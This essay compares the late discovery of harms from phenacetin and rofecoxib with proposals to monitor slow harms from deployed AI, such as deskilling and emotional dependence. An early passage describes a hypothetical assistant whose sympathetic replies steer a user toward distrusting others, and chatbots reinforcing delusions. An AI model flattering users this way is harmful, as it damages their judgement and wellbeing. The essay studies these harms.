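# Late-emerging harms of painkillers as a precedent for monitoring slow harms from deployed AI systems

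## Slow-onset harm and how medicines are watched after sale

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, especially after they go on sale. It exists because trials before approval miss harms that appear in ordinary use. Some of those harms take years to appear. Phenacetin, a painkiller sold from 1887, severely damaged the kidneys of people who had taken it heavily for years. In the 2020s, some researchers proposed similar monitoring for artificial intelligence (AI). Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic observation of an AI system's behaviour and effects once people are using it. Could the methods that track late harms from medicines also find late harms from AI systems already in wide use?

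Slow-onset harm appears only after long or repeated exposure, so no single use looks dangerous. For AI systems, the suspected cases include deskilling, which is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken over part of it, and emotional dependence, which is relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that disrupts a person's life and that they find hard to reduce. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a hypothetical case to investigate, in which a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies make other interpretations harder to consider. Clinicians have seen something similar. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes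 a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis.

Latency is the time between first exposure and the appearance of the harm. A latency of days or weeks is short, but phenacetin's was years. Latency determines how long a study must follow people. Cumulative dose is the total amount of exposure over a person's life or over a study. The length of a study limits the cumulative dose participants can reach during it. Someone who takes two tablets a day takes 730 in a year and 7,300 in ten.

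Detection also depends on the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs in people without the exposure. The limb defects that thalidomide caused around 1960 were otherwise so rare that a few cases stood out. Depression, loneliness and chronic kidney disease are common, so extra cases go unnoticed unless somebody compares the rates in people with and without the exposure.

### Measuring the excess

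In a cohort study, investigators follow people with and without the exposure and count how many in each group fall ill. Suppose 30 of 10,000 heavy painkiller users develop kidney failure over ten years, compared with 10 of 10,000 people who take none. The relative risk, the users' risk divided by the non-users' risk, is 3. A value of 1 would mean the same risk in both groups.

A case-control study starts from the illness instead. Investigators find 200 patients with kidney failure and 200 similar people without it, then look into what both groups took in the past. If 100 of the patients were heavy users and 100 were not, the odds of heavy use among patients are 1. If 50 of the people without kidney failure were heavy users and 150 were not, their odds are one third. Dividing 1 by one third gives an odds ratio of 3. For rare illnesses, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The case-control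 design suits slow harm because investigators don't have to wait years for the illness to appear, but it depends on records or memories of what people did years ago.

A relative risk based on few cases is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows by how much. If the same study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true value. For the 30 cases against 10, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A study a tenth of the size, with 3 cases against 1, would give the same relative risk of 3 but an interval from about 0.3 to 29, which is compatible with protection, no effect, or a very large increase in risk.

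### Why testing before release misses slow harm

If none of the *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, investigators can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/*n*, but they can't conclude that the drug is safe. This is called the rule of three. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* people escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

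*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies before a drug's approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants. If none of 3,000 people is harmed, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so nearly 1,000 patients could be injured if a million go on to take the drug. Consumer AI reaches far more people, and faster. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Among that many users, a risk just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 100,000 people harmed.

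The figure is a ceiling, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a methods paper on drug safety, explains that regulators also want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to a harm that surfaced only after sale. After a trial of 300 people, the ceiling is 1 in 100, which is high enough to label a reaction "common" even though it may be very rare.

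The rule of three also doesn't help much when the background rate is above zero. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver injury, that number would have bounded the risk at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver events in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

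A long delay before a harm appears is a bigger obstacle to detecting it than a small trial is, because paying for more participants does not help. If a harm starts only after five years of use, nobody in a one-year trial will suffer it, whether the trial has 3,000 participants or three million. The larger trial would justify an upper bound of 1 in a million on the risk during the first year, but that bound would not apply to later years, when the harm occurs.

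ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline, covers medicines that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The copy published by Japan's regulator, the PMDA, usually requires 300 to 600 patients to be treated for six months, in order to observe delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. (The rule of three gives the same lower figure, since 3/600 is 0.5%.) The guideline focuses on six months because, on the information then available, most adverse events first occur within the first few months of treatment. Out of concern that some uncommon events may become more frequent later, it also asks for at least 100 patients to be treated for a year. Seeing no events in 100 patients only rules out a risk above about 3 in 100. A drug with phenacetin's pattern of harm could pass such a test.

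AI developers can run far more tests than any drug company. If a developer checks a million chatbot replies and finds no unacceptable one, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million replies, provided that the replies are a fair sample. But nobody in that test used the product for six months. Li and colleagues warn against inferring from clean sampled outputs that sustained use is safe, and they call the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use "trajectory neglect". The same caution is long established in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, recommends two questions whenever a study reports zero events: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the investigators study, for how long? A test of outputs can be thorough where the harm is visible in the text, but it doesn't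 follow any users over time.

A developer could recruit several thousand volunteers and follow them for six months before release. That would be an improvement, but AI would then be only about as well tested as medicines are when they are approved.

### The chain of drug monitoring

After a medicine goes on sale, safety monitoring follows a chain of steps. First, a doctor, a patient or a company sends in a spontaneous report, which is an unsolicited account of harm suspected to come from a product. Analysts search the accumulated reports for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new possible link between product and harm and deserves investigation, but is not proof. To investigate, they need an exposure record of who took the drug, how much, for how long, and what became of them. Epidemiologists then run a causal study, usually a cohort or case-control study, to find out whether the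 drug causes the harm or is only associated with it. Throughout this process, the law requires the manufacturer to keep looking for harm, for example by filing safety reports at set points in the drug's life. Finally, the regulator changes the label, restricts sales or takes the product off the market, and should then check that the harm went down. A failure at one step undermines the later ones. For example, if no doctor connects a patient's failing kidney with a headache tablet bought over the counter, the analysts have no reports to search.

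### Who proposed the transfer to AI

The idea of copying this chain for AI began in hospitals. Peter Embí, then head of the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis, coined the word "algorithmovigilance". In a panel discussion reported by the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, he said that even the last large trials before a drug's approval, on thousands of people, are small next to the population that will use it, and that some adverse events go unnoticed unless someone tracks them after approval. He expected the same of algorithms. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) summarises the case he made in a medical journal that year. He used the word for the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care. He argued mainly that an algorithm's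 performance shifts with new data, settings and users, so a helpful tool can become harmful without anyone changing it.

Balendran and colleagues worked out the proposal in detail, drawing on five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, a standard vocabulary, assessment of cause, and publication of known harms. A report of an "adverse AI-system reaction" would include the software version, the hardware, the other systems involved and the sequence of events. They also address the objection that nobody fully understands how these models work, noting that regulators monitor some widely prescribed drugs that aren't fully understood either.

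When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they may stop it to see whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes give it again to see whether the reaction returns. Early proposals for algorithmovigilance adapt this test to AI by reproducing an error and then removing parts of the system one at a time to find the cause. This is sensible when a system misreads an image, but it does little for a radiologist who has gradually lost the ability to read scans unaided, because there is no error to reproduce. Early algorithmovigilance is designed mainly to find faults in the machine, so it can miss harm that builds up slowly in the people using it while it works as intended.

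Even for machine faults, monitoring has lagged well behind the proposals for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) is the proposal that bears most directly on slow harm. It compares AI oversight with aviation, financial auditing and medicines, and calls drug monitoring "the closest analogue" for harms that depend on a user's stage of life. Williams and Scurrell argue that dependence on a companion chatbot, displacement of skills and misplaced trust build up over months of interaction, and that no fixed checklist applied to outputs before release could detect them, even in principle.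 They want independent bodies to monitor systems in use, with separate baselines for each age group, because a jump in session length may reflect healthy interest in an adult but dependence in a teenager. They also want regulators to add up many reports of mild harm instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

Williams and Scurrell address the right problem, and their argument about checklists holds. The analogy is still thin, because they do not work out how an analyst would calculate a signal or who would hold the exposure records. They concede that it remains hard to separate harm due to AI from the effects of everything else in a person's surroundings. They also concede that they are extrapolating from research on adults when they suggest that handing over a skill while still learning it does lasting damage.

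### Who resists the analogy, and why

Some critics object to the drug model as a whole. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research organisation, called the question of whether the world needs an "FDA for AI" too crude to produce useful answers, and treated the agency's history as a source of lessons rather than a road map. One of its reasons is that a drug regulator can test a medicine against an agreed end point, whereas makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. This is a strong objection to requiring approval before sale, but a weaker one to monitoring afterwards, which has always had to look for harms that no company listed as an end point. Someone must still decide what counts as a case of emotional dependence, since no blood test can diagnose it.

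The AI Now Institute also points out that medicine has doctors, whose duty to their patients makes them a second line of defence when the regulator fails. Most people who talk to a chatbot have no such person, which threatens the first link of the chain. The people an AI system affects most are often job applicants, benefit claimants or suspects rather than its users.

Parikh and colleagues would rather borrow from environmental epidemiology, the study of exposures such as air pollution. AI reaches people who never chose it, adapts to each user, and changes whenever the developer updates the model, so they see it as more like part of the environment than a drug. They also note that government-mandated reporting gives drug researchers independent access to data, while AI companies control the data outsiders would need to study their products. Although they think exposure to AI differs from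 taking a drug, they would keep much of the approach used to monitor drugs, including registries of AI exposure modelled on pharmacovigilance networks.

The hardest objection to the drug comparison is that a drug typically has a stable composition, while an AI system may change through updates, retraining or a new setting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which came out of a workshop of researchers, accepts the comparison as a rule of thumb but warns against stretching it for this reason. Medicines were not quite that simple either, since companies usually sold phenacetin mixed with aspirin and caffeine. But the difference is a serious problem for slow harms in particular. If a harm takes two years to appear and the developer replaces the model every few months, no user has two years' exposure to any one version. Investigators would have to define the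 exposure more broadly, such as use of companion chatbots in general or of a feature like memory across sessions. They would then have to show that the systems they had grouped together affect users in similar ways.

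## Two painkillers whose harms appeared late: phenacetin and rofecoxib

Phenacetin had been on sale for 66 years before two Zurich doctors mentioned headache remedies and an unexplained kidney disease in the same paper. Mihatsch, Khanlari and Brunner (2006), in *Obituary to analgesic nephropathy*, write that phenacetin and similar painkillers caused acute complications but no long-term side effects as long as people took them singly. Manufacturers then combined them with each other and with caffeine, and in the 1940s and early 1950s the mixtures came into widespread, addictive use. In Switzerland, this use was therefore perhaps ten years old when the first suspicion appeared in print. A launch date is a poor guide to when slow harm should start to show, because heavy use may begin decades later.

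Reports of kidney damage took longer to appear in Australia. Companies there had sold "APC" powders (aspirin, phenacetin and caffeine) since the 1920s, but the first reports came out in the early 1960s.

### How phenacetin's harm stayed hidden

According to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a sachet of Bex or Vincent's, the two well-known brands of powder, might hold 420 mg of aspirin, 420 mg of phenacetin and 160 mg of caffeine. That is about a standard dose of aspirin with the caffeine of two or three espressos. Anyone could buy the powders without a prescription, so doctors had no record of who was taking what. Asking patients didn't help much either, since up to 80% of heavy users denied their use.

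Many users were addicted. In her memoir, *A clinician with a passion for pathology* (2000), Priscilla Kincaid-Smith, the kidney specialist who did much to expose the problem in Australia, recalls patients who found cigarettes easier to give up than painkillers. They seemed to want the effect on their mood more than the pain relief. In a 1998 interview with the Australian Academy of Science, *Professor Priscilla Kincaid-Smith, nephrologist*, she described people who kept powders by the bed and took a couple to start the day. They took more every few hours, often for a headache probably caused by withdrawal from the caffeine in the powders. Many took 30 or 40 doses a day. Factories handed the powders out free, and she remembered supermarket trolleys with two boxes of 144 on top as the week's supply, enough for one person taking about 40 a day.

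*Analgesic nephropathy* (Nanra, Stuart-Taylor and colleagues, 1978) cites a remark from 1907 that headache powders were to Australian women what drink was to Australian men. People already recognised that the powders played a part in diseases of the heart and gut, but no one reported the damage to the kidneys for another half-century.

One reason is that failing kidneys cause few symptoms at first. The NHMRC describes a study of 500 patients from the region around Newcastle, north of Sydney. Those with kidney disease had usually taken 3 to 12 powders a day for 5 to 15 years by the time the disease became apparent. At 420 mg of phenacetin a powder, that adds up to roughly 2 to 28 kilograms. Many people had been ill for years without knowing it, until an infection or some other strain overwhelmed their kidneys. In Brisbane, pathologists who examined kidneys from more than 2,000 autopsies found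 painkiller damage in many people who had died of something else.

Family doctors were badly placed to notice the harm. Ranjit Nanra, who led the Newcastle research, estimated that about 50,000 people in the region were addicted to painkillers. Over four years, 407 patients came to the Royal Newcastle Hospital with kidney disease from painkillers, or about 100 a year. If both figures are roughly right, about 1 in 500 of the people addicted came to the hospital with the disease each year. A family doctor with 50 such patients would have seen one new case in ten years. The true rate must have been higher, since many people never reached the hospital, but those that did were the cases a family doctor could see.

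### The Zurich papers

From 1950 the pathologist Hans Ulrich Zollinger and the physician Otto Spühler warned that chronic interstitial nephritis, a slow inflammation and scarring of the tissue between the kidney's tubules, was becoming more common. Their 1953 paper described 44 cases, 30 of them with autopsies. They wrote in its summary that the cause was still unclear, but that they suspected sulfonamides and antibiotics because the disease had appeared as doctors began to use those drugs widely. The timing fitted the painkiller mixtures just as well, along with anything else that had spread through Switzerland in those years.

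In the body of the paper, Spühler and Zollinger noted that 13 of the 44 patients had long abused Saridon or other headache remedies. Another had abused Sedormid, a sedative, for ten years. Saridon contained phenacetin, but the word "phenacetin" does not appear in the paper.

Spühler and Zollinger also saw why the clue might mislead. Chronic kidney failure lets waste products build up in the blood, which can cause constant headaches. They said they could not tell whether the pills had ruined the kidneys or the kidney disease had led the patients to take the pills. The second possibility is an example of reverse causation, in which an early stage of the harm leads people to use the product, making the product look like the cause. It turned out not to be the main explanation, but nobody could have ruled it out by studying only patients who were already ill.

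Spühler and Zollinger also had no comparison group, so no one could tell whether 13 out of 44 (30%) was a lot. If 30% of similar people in Zurich with healthy kidneys were also abusing headache remedies, the odds ratio would be 1 and the clue would be worthless. If only 5% were, the odds ratio would be about 8. Swiss researchers did not start following a group of users and non-users until 1968.

Later writers made the discovery sound quicker and simpler than it was. Dubach, Rosner and colleagues (1978), in *Epidemiological study in Switzerland*, say that Spühler and Zollinger first drew attention to the link between painkiller abuse and kidney damage in 1950. Nanra and colleagues say the pair linked phenacetin compounds in 1953 to a disease involving both interstitial nephritis and renal papillary necrosis (the death of tissue at the inner tips of the kidney). Velvart, Lorent and Gujer (1976),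 in *Tödliche Nierenerkrankungen als Folge des Schmerzmittelmissbrauchs in der Schweiz*, also give 1953, and trace the term "phenacetin nephritis" to a 1957 paper.

The original papers suggest that the link to phenacetin emerged more slowly. In 1950 Spühler and Zollinger described the disease. In 1953 they mentioned headache remedies in passing but mainly suspected other drugs. A reader at the time would have had good reason to investigate sulfonamides. Kincaid-Smith found almost no mention of papillary necrosis in the 1953 description. In 1955 Zollinger, writing alone, first put phenacetin-containing painkillers in a title, with Saridon as his example.

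Researchers had also mistaken a consequence, the inflammation and shrinkage of the kidney, for the main disease. Mihatsch and colleagues describe the sequence as pathologists later understood it: the smallest blood vessels in the inner kidney thicken and harden, the tips of the kidney die, and only then does the rest of the organ become inflamed and shrink. Researchers did not recognise the damage to the small vessels until the 1970s. By then, pathologists in Basle had found that papillary necrosis, the death of the kidney's tips, had become much more common among people whose autopsies showed chronic interstitial nephritis, rising from 2.7% in 1938–1942 to 57% in 1958–1962. Closer examination of the tips may explain some of this twentyfold increase, but probably not all of it.

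### A factory town in Sweden

In Huskvarna, a Swedish town with a large arms factory, a local doctor named Hjorton had a powder that became popular during the influenza epidemic of 1918. It contained phenacetin, caffeine and another painkiller called phenazone. The townspeople kept taking it after the epidemic ended, and factory workers used it as a pick-me-up. Grimlund (1963), in *Phenacetin and renal damage at a Swedish factory*, described the damage to their kidneys. In 2025, Svensk Medicinhistorisk Tidskrift, a Swedish journal of medical history, published Bo S. Lindberg's article "Doctor Hjorton's dangerous powder".

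The harm was much easier to see in a factory town. At the Newcastle rate of roughly 1 case a year per 500 heavy users, a doctor with 50 heavy users would see one case in ten years, while a doctor responsible for a workforce with 1,000 would see two a year. The workers took the same powder for the same reasons, so a doctor who asked about it would quickly hear the same answer from different patients. The Swiss watch industry offered a similar opportunity, and by 1958 researchers were studying drug abuse at one of its large companies.

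### The autopsy rooms of London and Melbourne

Priscilla Kincaid-Smith trained in pathology and then in clinical medicine at Hammersmith Hospital in London, where she visited the autopsy room every day. She moved to Melbourne at the end of 1958. On her first day at the Alfred Hospital, early in 1959, she looked at that day's autopsies and saw kidneys from three patients, all with black, dead tips and wasted tissue above them. The pathologist told her this was papillary necrosis, a common complication of kidney infection. She replied that it didn't occur with kidney infections in London, but she later wrote that she didn't think he believed her.

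The pathologist's answer was plausible. Infection can cause papillary necrosis, and Kincaid-Smith had seen an occasional acute case in England. But she had never seen this chronic, blackened form, let alone in three patients at once. He saw it so often that he no longer thought it needed explaining.

Kincaid-Smith's husband, Ken Fairley, a doctor at another Melbourne hospital, made the connection with painkillers. A stomach specialist there had been sending him patients who had both stomach ulcers and failing kidneys. Fairley took careful histories and found that these patients were swallowing enormous quantities of APC powder. Some of them passed small black fragments in their urine. Kincaid-Smith examined the fragments under a microscope and recognised them as pieces of the same dead tissue she had seen in autopsies. This linked the autopsy findings to the patients' use of APC powder. The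 disease was later called analgesic nephropathy, meaning chronic kidney disease attributed to years of heavy painkiller use.

In a survey of all patients who died at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, 8.7% had papillary necrosis. Nanra and colleagues put the rate at 3.6% to 20% of autopsies at major Australian hospitals, compared with 0.1% to 4% elsewhere in the world. At the Royal Newcastle Hospital, a third of everyone who came to the kidney unit had analgesic nephropathy. Painkillers accounted for 20% of patients on dialysis or with a transplant in Australia, compared with 5.5% in Canada and 3.1% in Europe.

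But the European average made analgesic nephropathy look like a minor problem, when in some countries it was as bad as in Australia. Mihatsch and colleagues report that in 1980 more than 25% of Swiss patients starting dialysis or receiving a transplant had the disease, as did about 20% of those in Belgium.

European kidney specialists were not persuaded at first. When Kincaid-Smith and her colleagues presented their evidence at a congress in Prague in 1963, the Europeans objected that black tips and papillary necrosis were rare, and that the Australian kidneys were too large. Swiss phenacetin kidneys were small and looked moth-eaten, so the Europeans concluded that the Australians were describing a different disease. Kincaid-Smith thought the Swiss kidneys showed a later stage of the same disease, after the dead tips had fallen away and the kidney had shrunk. The later account of how the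 damage develops supports her, as do the Basle autopsies, where papillary necrosis was common by then. The two sides also disagreed about what to call the disease, because the Australians had patients who got worse after switching from phenacetin to paracetamol. The argument over which ingredient was to blame went on for decades.

Researchers had to keep looking for harms after the kidney disease was established to find that painkillers also raised the risk of cancer. In 1965, 12 years after the first full description of the kidney disease, Swedish researchers reported tumours of the urinary tract in people who had abused painkillers. A later study of 67 Sydney patients with cancer of the renal pelvis, the part of the kidney where urine collects, found that moderate use of painkillers doubled the risk of this cancer and heavy use raised it 6 to 16 times.

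### What made the discovery possible

The black kidney tips mattered most because ordinary kidney failure could have had dozens of causes, and the deaths would have disappeared into the general count, as many surely did. The unusual damage let Kincaid-Smith treat three patients as one problem, then match patients who had died with living ones. But the damage was less distinctive than it seems in hindsight, because doctors first had to know what it differed from. The Melbourne pathologist saw it regularly and thought it was infection, and specialists in Prague who saw pictures of it thought it was a different disease.

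Kincaid-Smith knew that papillary necrosis was unusually common in Melbourne because she had worked in London, where there were few heavy users. London was in effect an informal comparison group. She had no counts from it, only her memory of daily visits over several years, but that was enough because the difference between the two cities was so large. If papillary necrosis had been only twice as common in Melbourne, she probably would not have noticed.

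Phenacetin use varied enormously between countries, towns and even factories, so a doctor could move from a place with little exposure, such as London in the 1950s, to one with a great deal. This precedent is worrying for AI because popular chatbots spread so quickly that they leave fewer places with little exposure. Some variation remains, for example between schools that ban a system and schools that don't, or between hospitals that adopt it early and late, and it is worth recording before it disappears.

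The discovery also depended on routine hospital autopsies, which had not been set up to monitor painkillers. Hospitals performed them on people who had died of many different causes, so the Melbourne and Brisbane surveys could count kidney disease in painkiller users who had never complained of kidney trouble. If doctors had examined only patients with symptoms, they would have missed the early cases and found the late ones mixed up with every other kind of kidney failure. A comparable routine for deskilling would be a regular test of unaided work, given to everyone, not only people whose mistakes had attracted attention.

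### Rofecoxib and the ordinary heart attack

The American company Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, mainly for arthritis. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Autopsies could not have exposed this harm in the same way, because a heart attack in someone taking rofecoxib looks like any other. Most people with arthritis are middle-aged or older, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack would blame age, smoking or blood pressure, and would rarely think to report the painkiller.

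Merck designed rofecoxib to cause less stomach damage than older anti-inflammatory painkillers, which block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, while blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection against its own acid. Rofecoxib blocked COX-2 almost exclusively. But the two enzymes also have opposite effects on clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clots, and the lining of the blood vessels uses COX-2 to make one that prevents them. A drug that blocks only COX-2 may therefore make clots more likely. Pharmacologists had raised this possibility before the drug went on sale, but they could not tell from a plausible mechanism alone whether the effect was big enough to matter.

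The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported on 8,076 patients, followed for a median of nine months. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the usual long-term dose, and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. The rofecoxib group had fewer serious stomach problems, such as ulcers and bleeding, with 2.1 per 100 patients per year against 4.5 on naproxen.

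But 17 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The published paper presented this as a lower risk for naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7), rather than a higher risk for rofecoxib. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib lacks this benefit. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether this explanation was right.

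Merck's explanation was doubtful because naproxen would have had to protect the heart far better than aspirin does to account for the whole difference. Aspirin prevents about a third of heart attacks in people at high risk. If naproxen did the same and rofecoxib had no effect, 4 heart attacks on naproxen would correspond to 6 on rofecoxib, but there were 17. Chance might have widened the gap, since 4 is a very small number.

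In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, disclosed that three more patients on rofecoxib had suffered heart attacks than the paper reported, bringing the count to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. The researchers had stopped counting heart problems about a month before they stopped counting stomach problems, so they measured the drug's harm over a shorter period than its benefit. They defended the omission by saying that the three heart attacks happened after the planned cut-off. The editors objected that at least two of the authors had known about them well before publication.

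### The placebo trial and the 18-month claim

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004 because of another trial, APPROVe, which was testing whether the drug could prevent polyps from growing back in the bowel. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which ruled out the naproxen explanation. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The 2,586 participants were due to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem due to a clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% interval 1.19 to 3.11).

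At the placebo rate, about 24 of the 46 people on rofecoxib would have had such an event anyway. The drug accounted for roughly 22 of the events, but no doctor could have told which ones by examining the 46 people. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have expected about one extra case every three years, in addition to about one that would have happened anyway. VIGOR and APPROVe revealed the harm to the heart, though neither was designed to find it, because patients were randomly assigned to take the drug or not and researchers counted the heart attacks in both groups.

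Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, and that the two groups had similar rates until then. If they were right, the millions of people who had taken rofecoxib for a few months faced no extra risk from it, and Merck had a strong defence against many of the lawsuits that followed. Rofecoxib's harm would also be slow-onset in the strict sense, like phenacetin's.

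The claim did not hold up. It rested on a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed over time. The paper described a test that used the logarithm of time, but the researchers had used time itself, which gave a *p*-value of 0.01. The test described in the paper gave 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In 2006 the journal published a correction and removed the statements about 18 months. The claim would have been weak even without the error, because few people had heart attacks or strokes in the first 18 months. With so few events, two curves can run close together by chance even if one group is at higher risk from the start.

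Other evidence suggested that the risk began earlier. In VIGOR, which used a higher dose, the difference emerged within months. *Time variations in the risk of myocardial infarction among elderly users of COX-2 inhibitors* (Lévesque, Brophy and Zhang, 2006) found a raised risk among older Canadians soon after they first took rofecoxib. The original APPROVe analysis also excluded events more than 14 days after a person stopped taking the drug, so it could not show whether the risk lasted longer than that.

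Phenacetin took years to damage a person's kidneys, whereas rofecoxib could probably harm someone within weeks or months. Rofecoxib's harm took years to detect because nobody had made a large enough comparison. Investigators who find a problem several years after an AI system's release should not assume that the problem took several years of use to develop, or they may wrongly reassure new users.

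### The comparison in ordinary medical records

Researchers can also get a comparison group from medical records. Graham, Campen and colleagues did this in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated with cyclo-oxygenase 2 selective and non-selective non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005), using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation in California that insures and treats its members. They covered about 1.4 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers between 1999 and 2001. During 2.3 million person-years of follow-up, 8,143 of them had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, a rate of 3.5 per 1,000 people per year. The researchers matched these cases with 31,496 members of the same age and sex who had had neither, and used pharmacy records to find out what each person was taking at the time.

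They compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type. This was sensible because doctors prescribed the two for similar patients, whereas people who take no painkillers are likely to be healthier. The odds ratio was 1.59, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.32. For doses above 25 mg a day it was 3.58, but the interval was wide, from 1.27 to 10.11, because few people took that much. Naproxen showed no sign of protecting the heart. Its users had an odds ratio of 1.14 compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers some time before.

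Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That figure is much less certain than the odds ratios, because it applies relative risks from trials to all users, who differed in age, health and dose. The records also held little about smoking or aspirin bought without a prescription, so the researchers telephoned a sample of the comparison group to ask. But the study's findings agreed with the randomised trials, and they came from data that Kaiser had collected during routine care. The data ended in 2001, nearly three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

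An odds ratio of 1.59 is far too small for any doctor to notice, but for a harm as common as heart attacks it can mean tens of thousands of extra cases. Kincaid-Smith could see without statistics that something was wrong in Melbourne, because the damage was almost unknown where she came from. Some suspected harms of AI may also be noticeable in individual cases. A delusion that a user has built up with a chatbot over several weeks leaves a transcript, and a psychiatrist who reads it may recognise the pattern in the next patient. Loneliness, depression and poorer judgement at work are more like heart attacks, in that only a comparison group can reveal the extra cases.

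## What has been measured of slow harms from AI systems

Researchers have begun to make such comparisons for AI, mostly in trials of three or four weeks. Researchers in the rofecoxib trials could count heart attacks because doctors broadly agree on what counts as one, but those who study chatbots first have to decide what to measure. Li and colleagues point out that a change in a user is not harmful in itself, since people often ask for advice because they want to change, and some come away feeling less lonely. They argue that identifying a harm requires specifying an adverse outcome and then examining how it relates to AI use.

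### Emotional dependence

Someone who enjoys chatting with a companion app every evening counts as emotionally dependent only if the habit is also hard to reduce and disrupts their life.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came close to measuring slow harms from AI systems. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions by adding a "steering vector" to the internal calculations of an open model to turn its friendliness up or down. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest made jokes, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship.

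People who talked to a warm version of an AI reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to a cold one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. But the gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

In addiction research, wanting something more while liking it less is a warning sign. Kirk and colleagues therefore defined a case as anyone whose sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the month while their liking for it fell. Of all participants, 23% met this definition. The researchers estimated that there was one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When people with a warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate was one extra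 case for every 11 people.

The first of those estimates implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot met the definition, and about 21% of people with a cold one. With so many people showing signs of dependence on even a cold chatbot, the definition probably includes many who aren't in trouble. The evidence for a difference is also weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a *p*-value of 0.025. A two-sided test, which is more common, would give about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. Ratings of sadness and liking also don't measure whether someone has lost sleep or friends over a chatbot, or has tried to stop and failed.

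The trial also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were half as high in a separate group who had had only one conversation. Politeness must account for some of the goodbyes, but it alone doesn't explain why a month of conversations made them more common.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Without the word-game group, anyone who saw participants going back to their chatbot might have taken it for the start of an addiction.

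### Loneliness, mood and other people

Loneliness and depression are easier to define, because psychologists have used standard questionnaires for them for decades. A case might be someone whose score passes an agreed cutoff, but the chatbot trials compare average scores.

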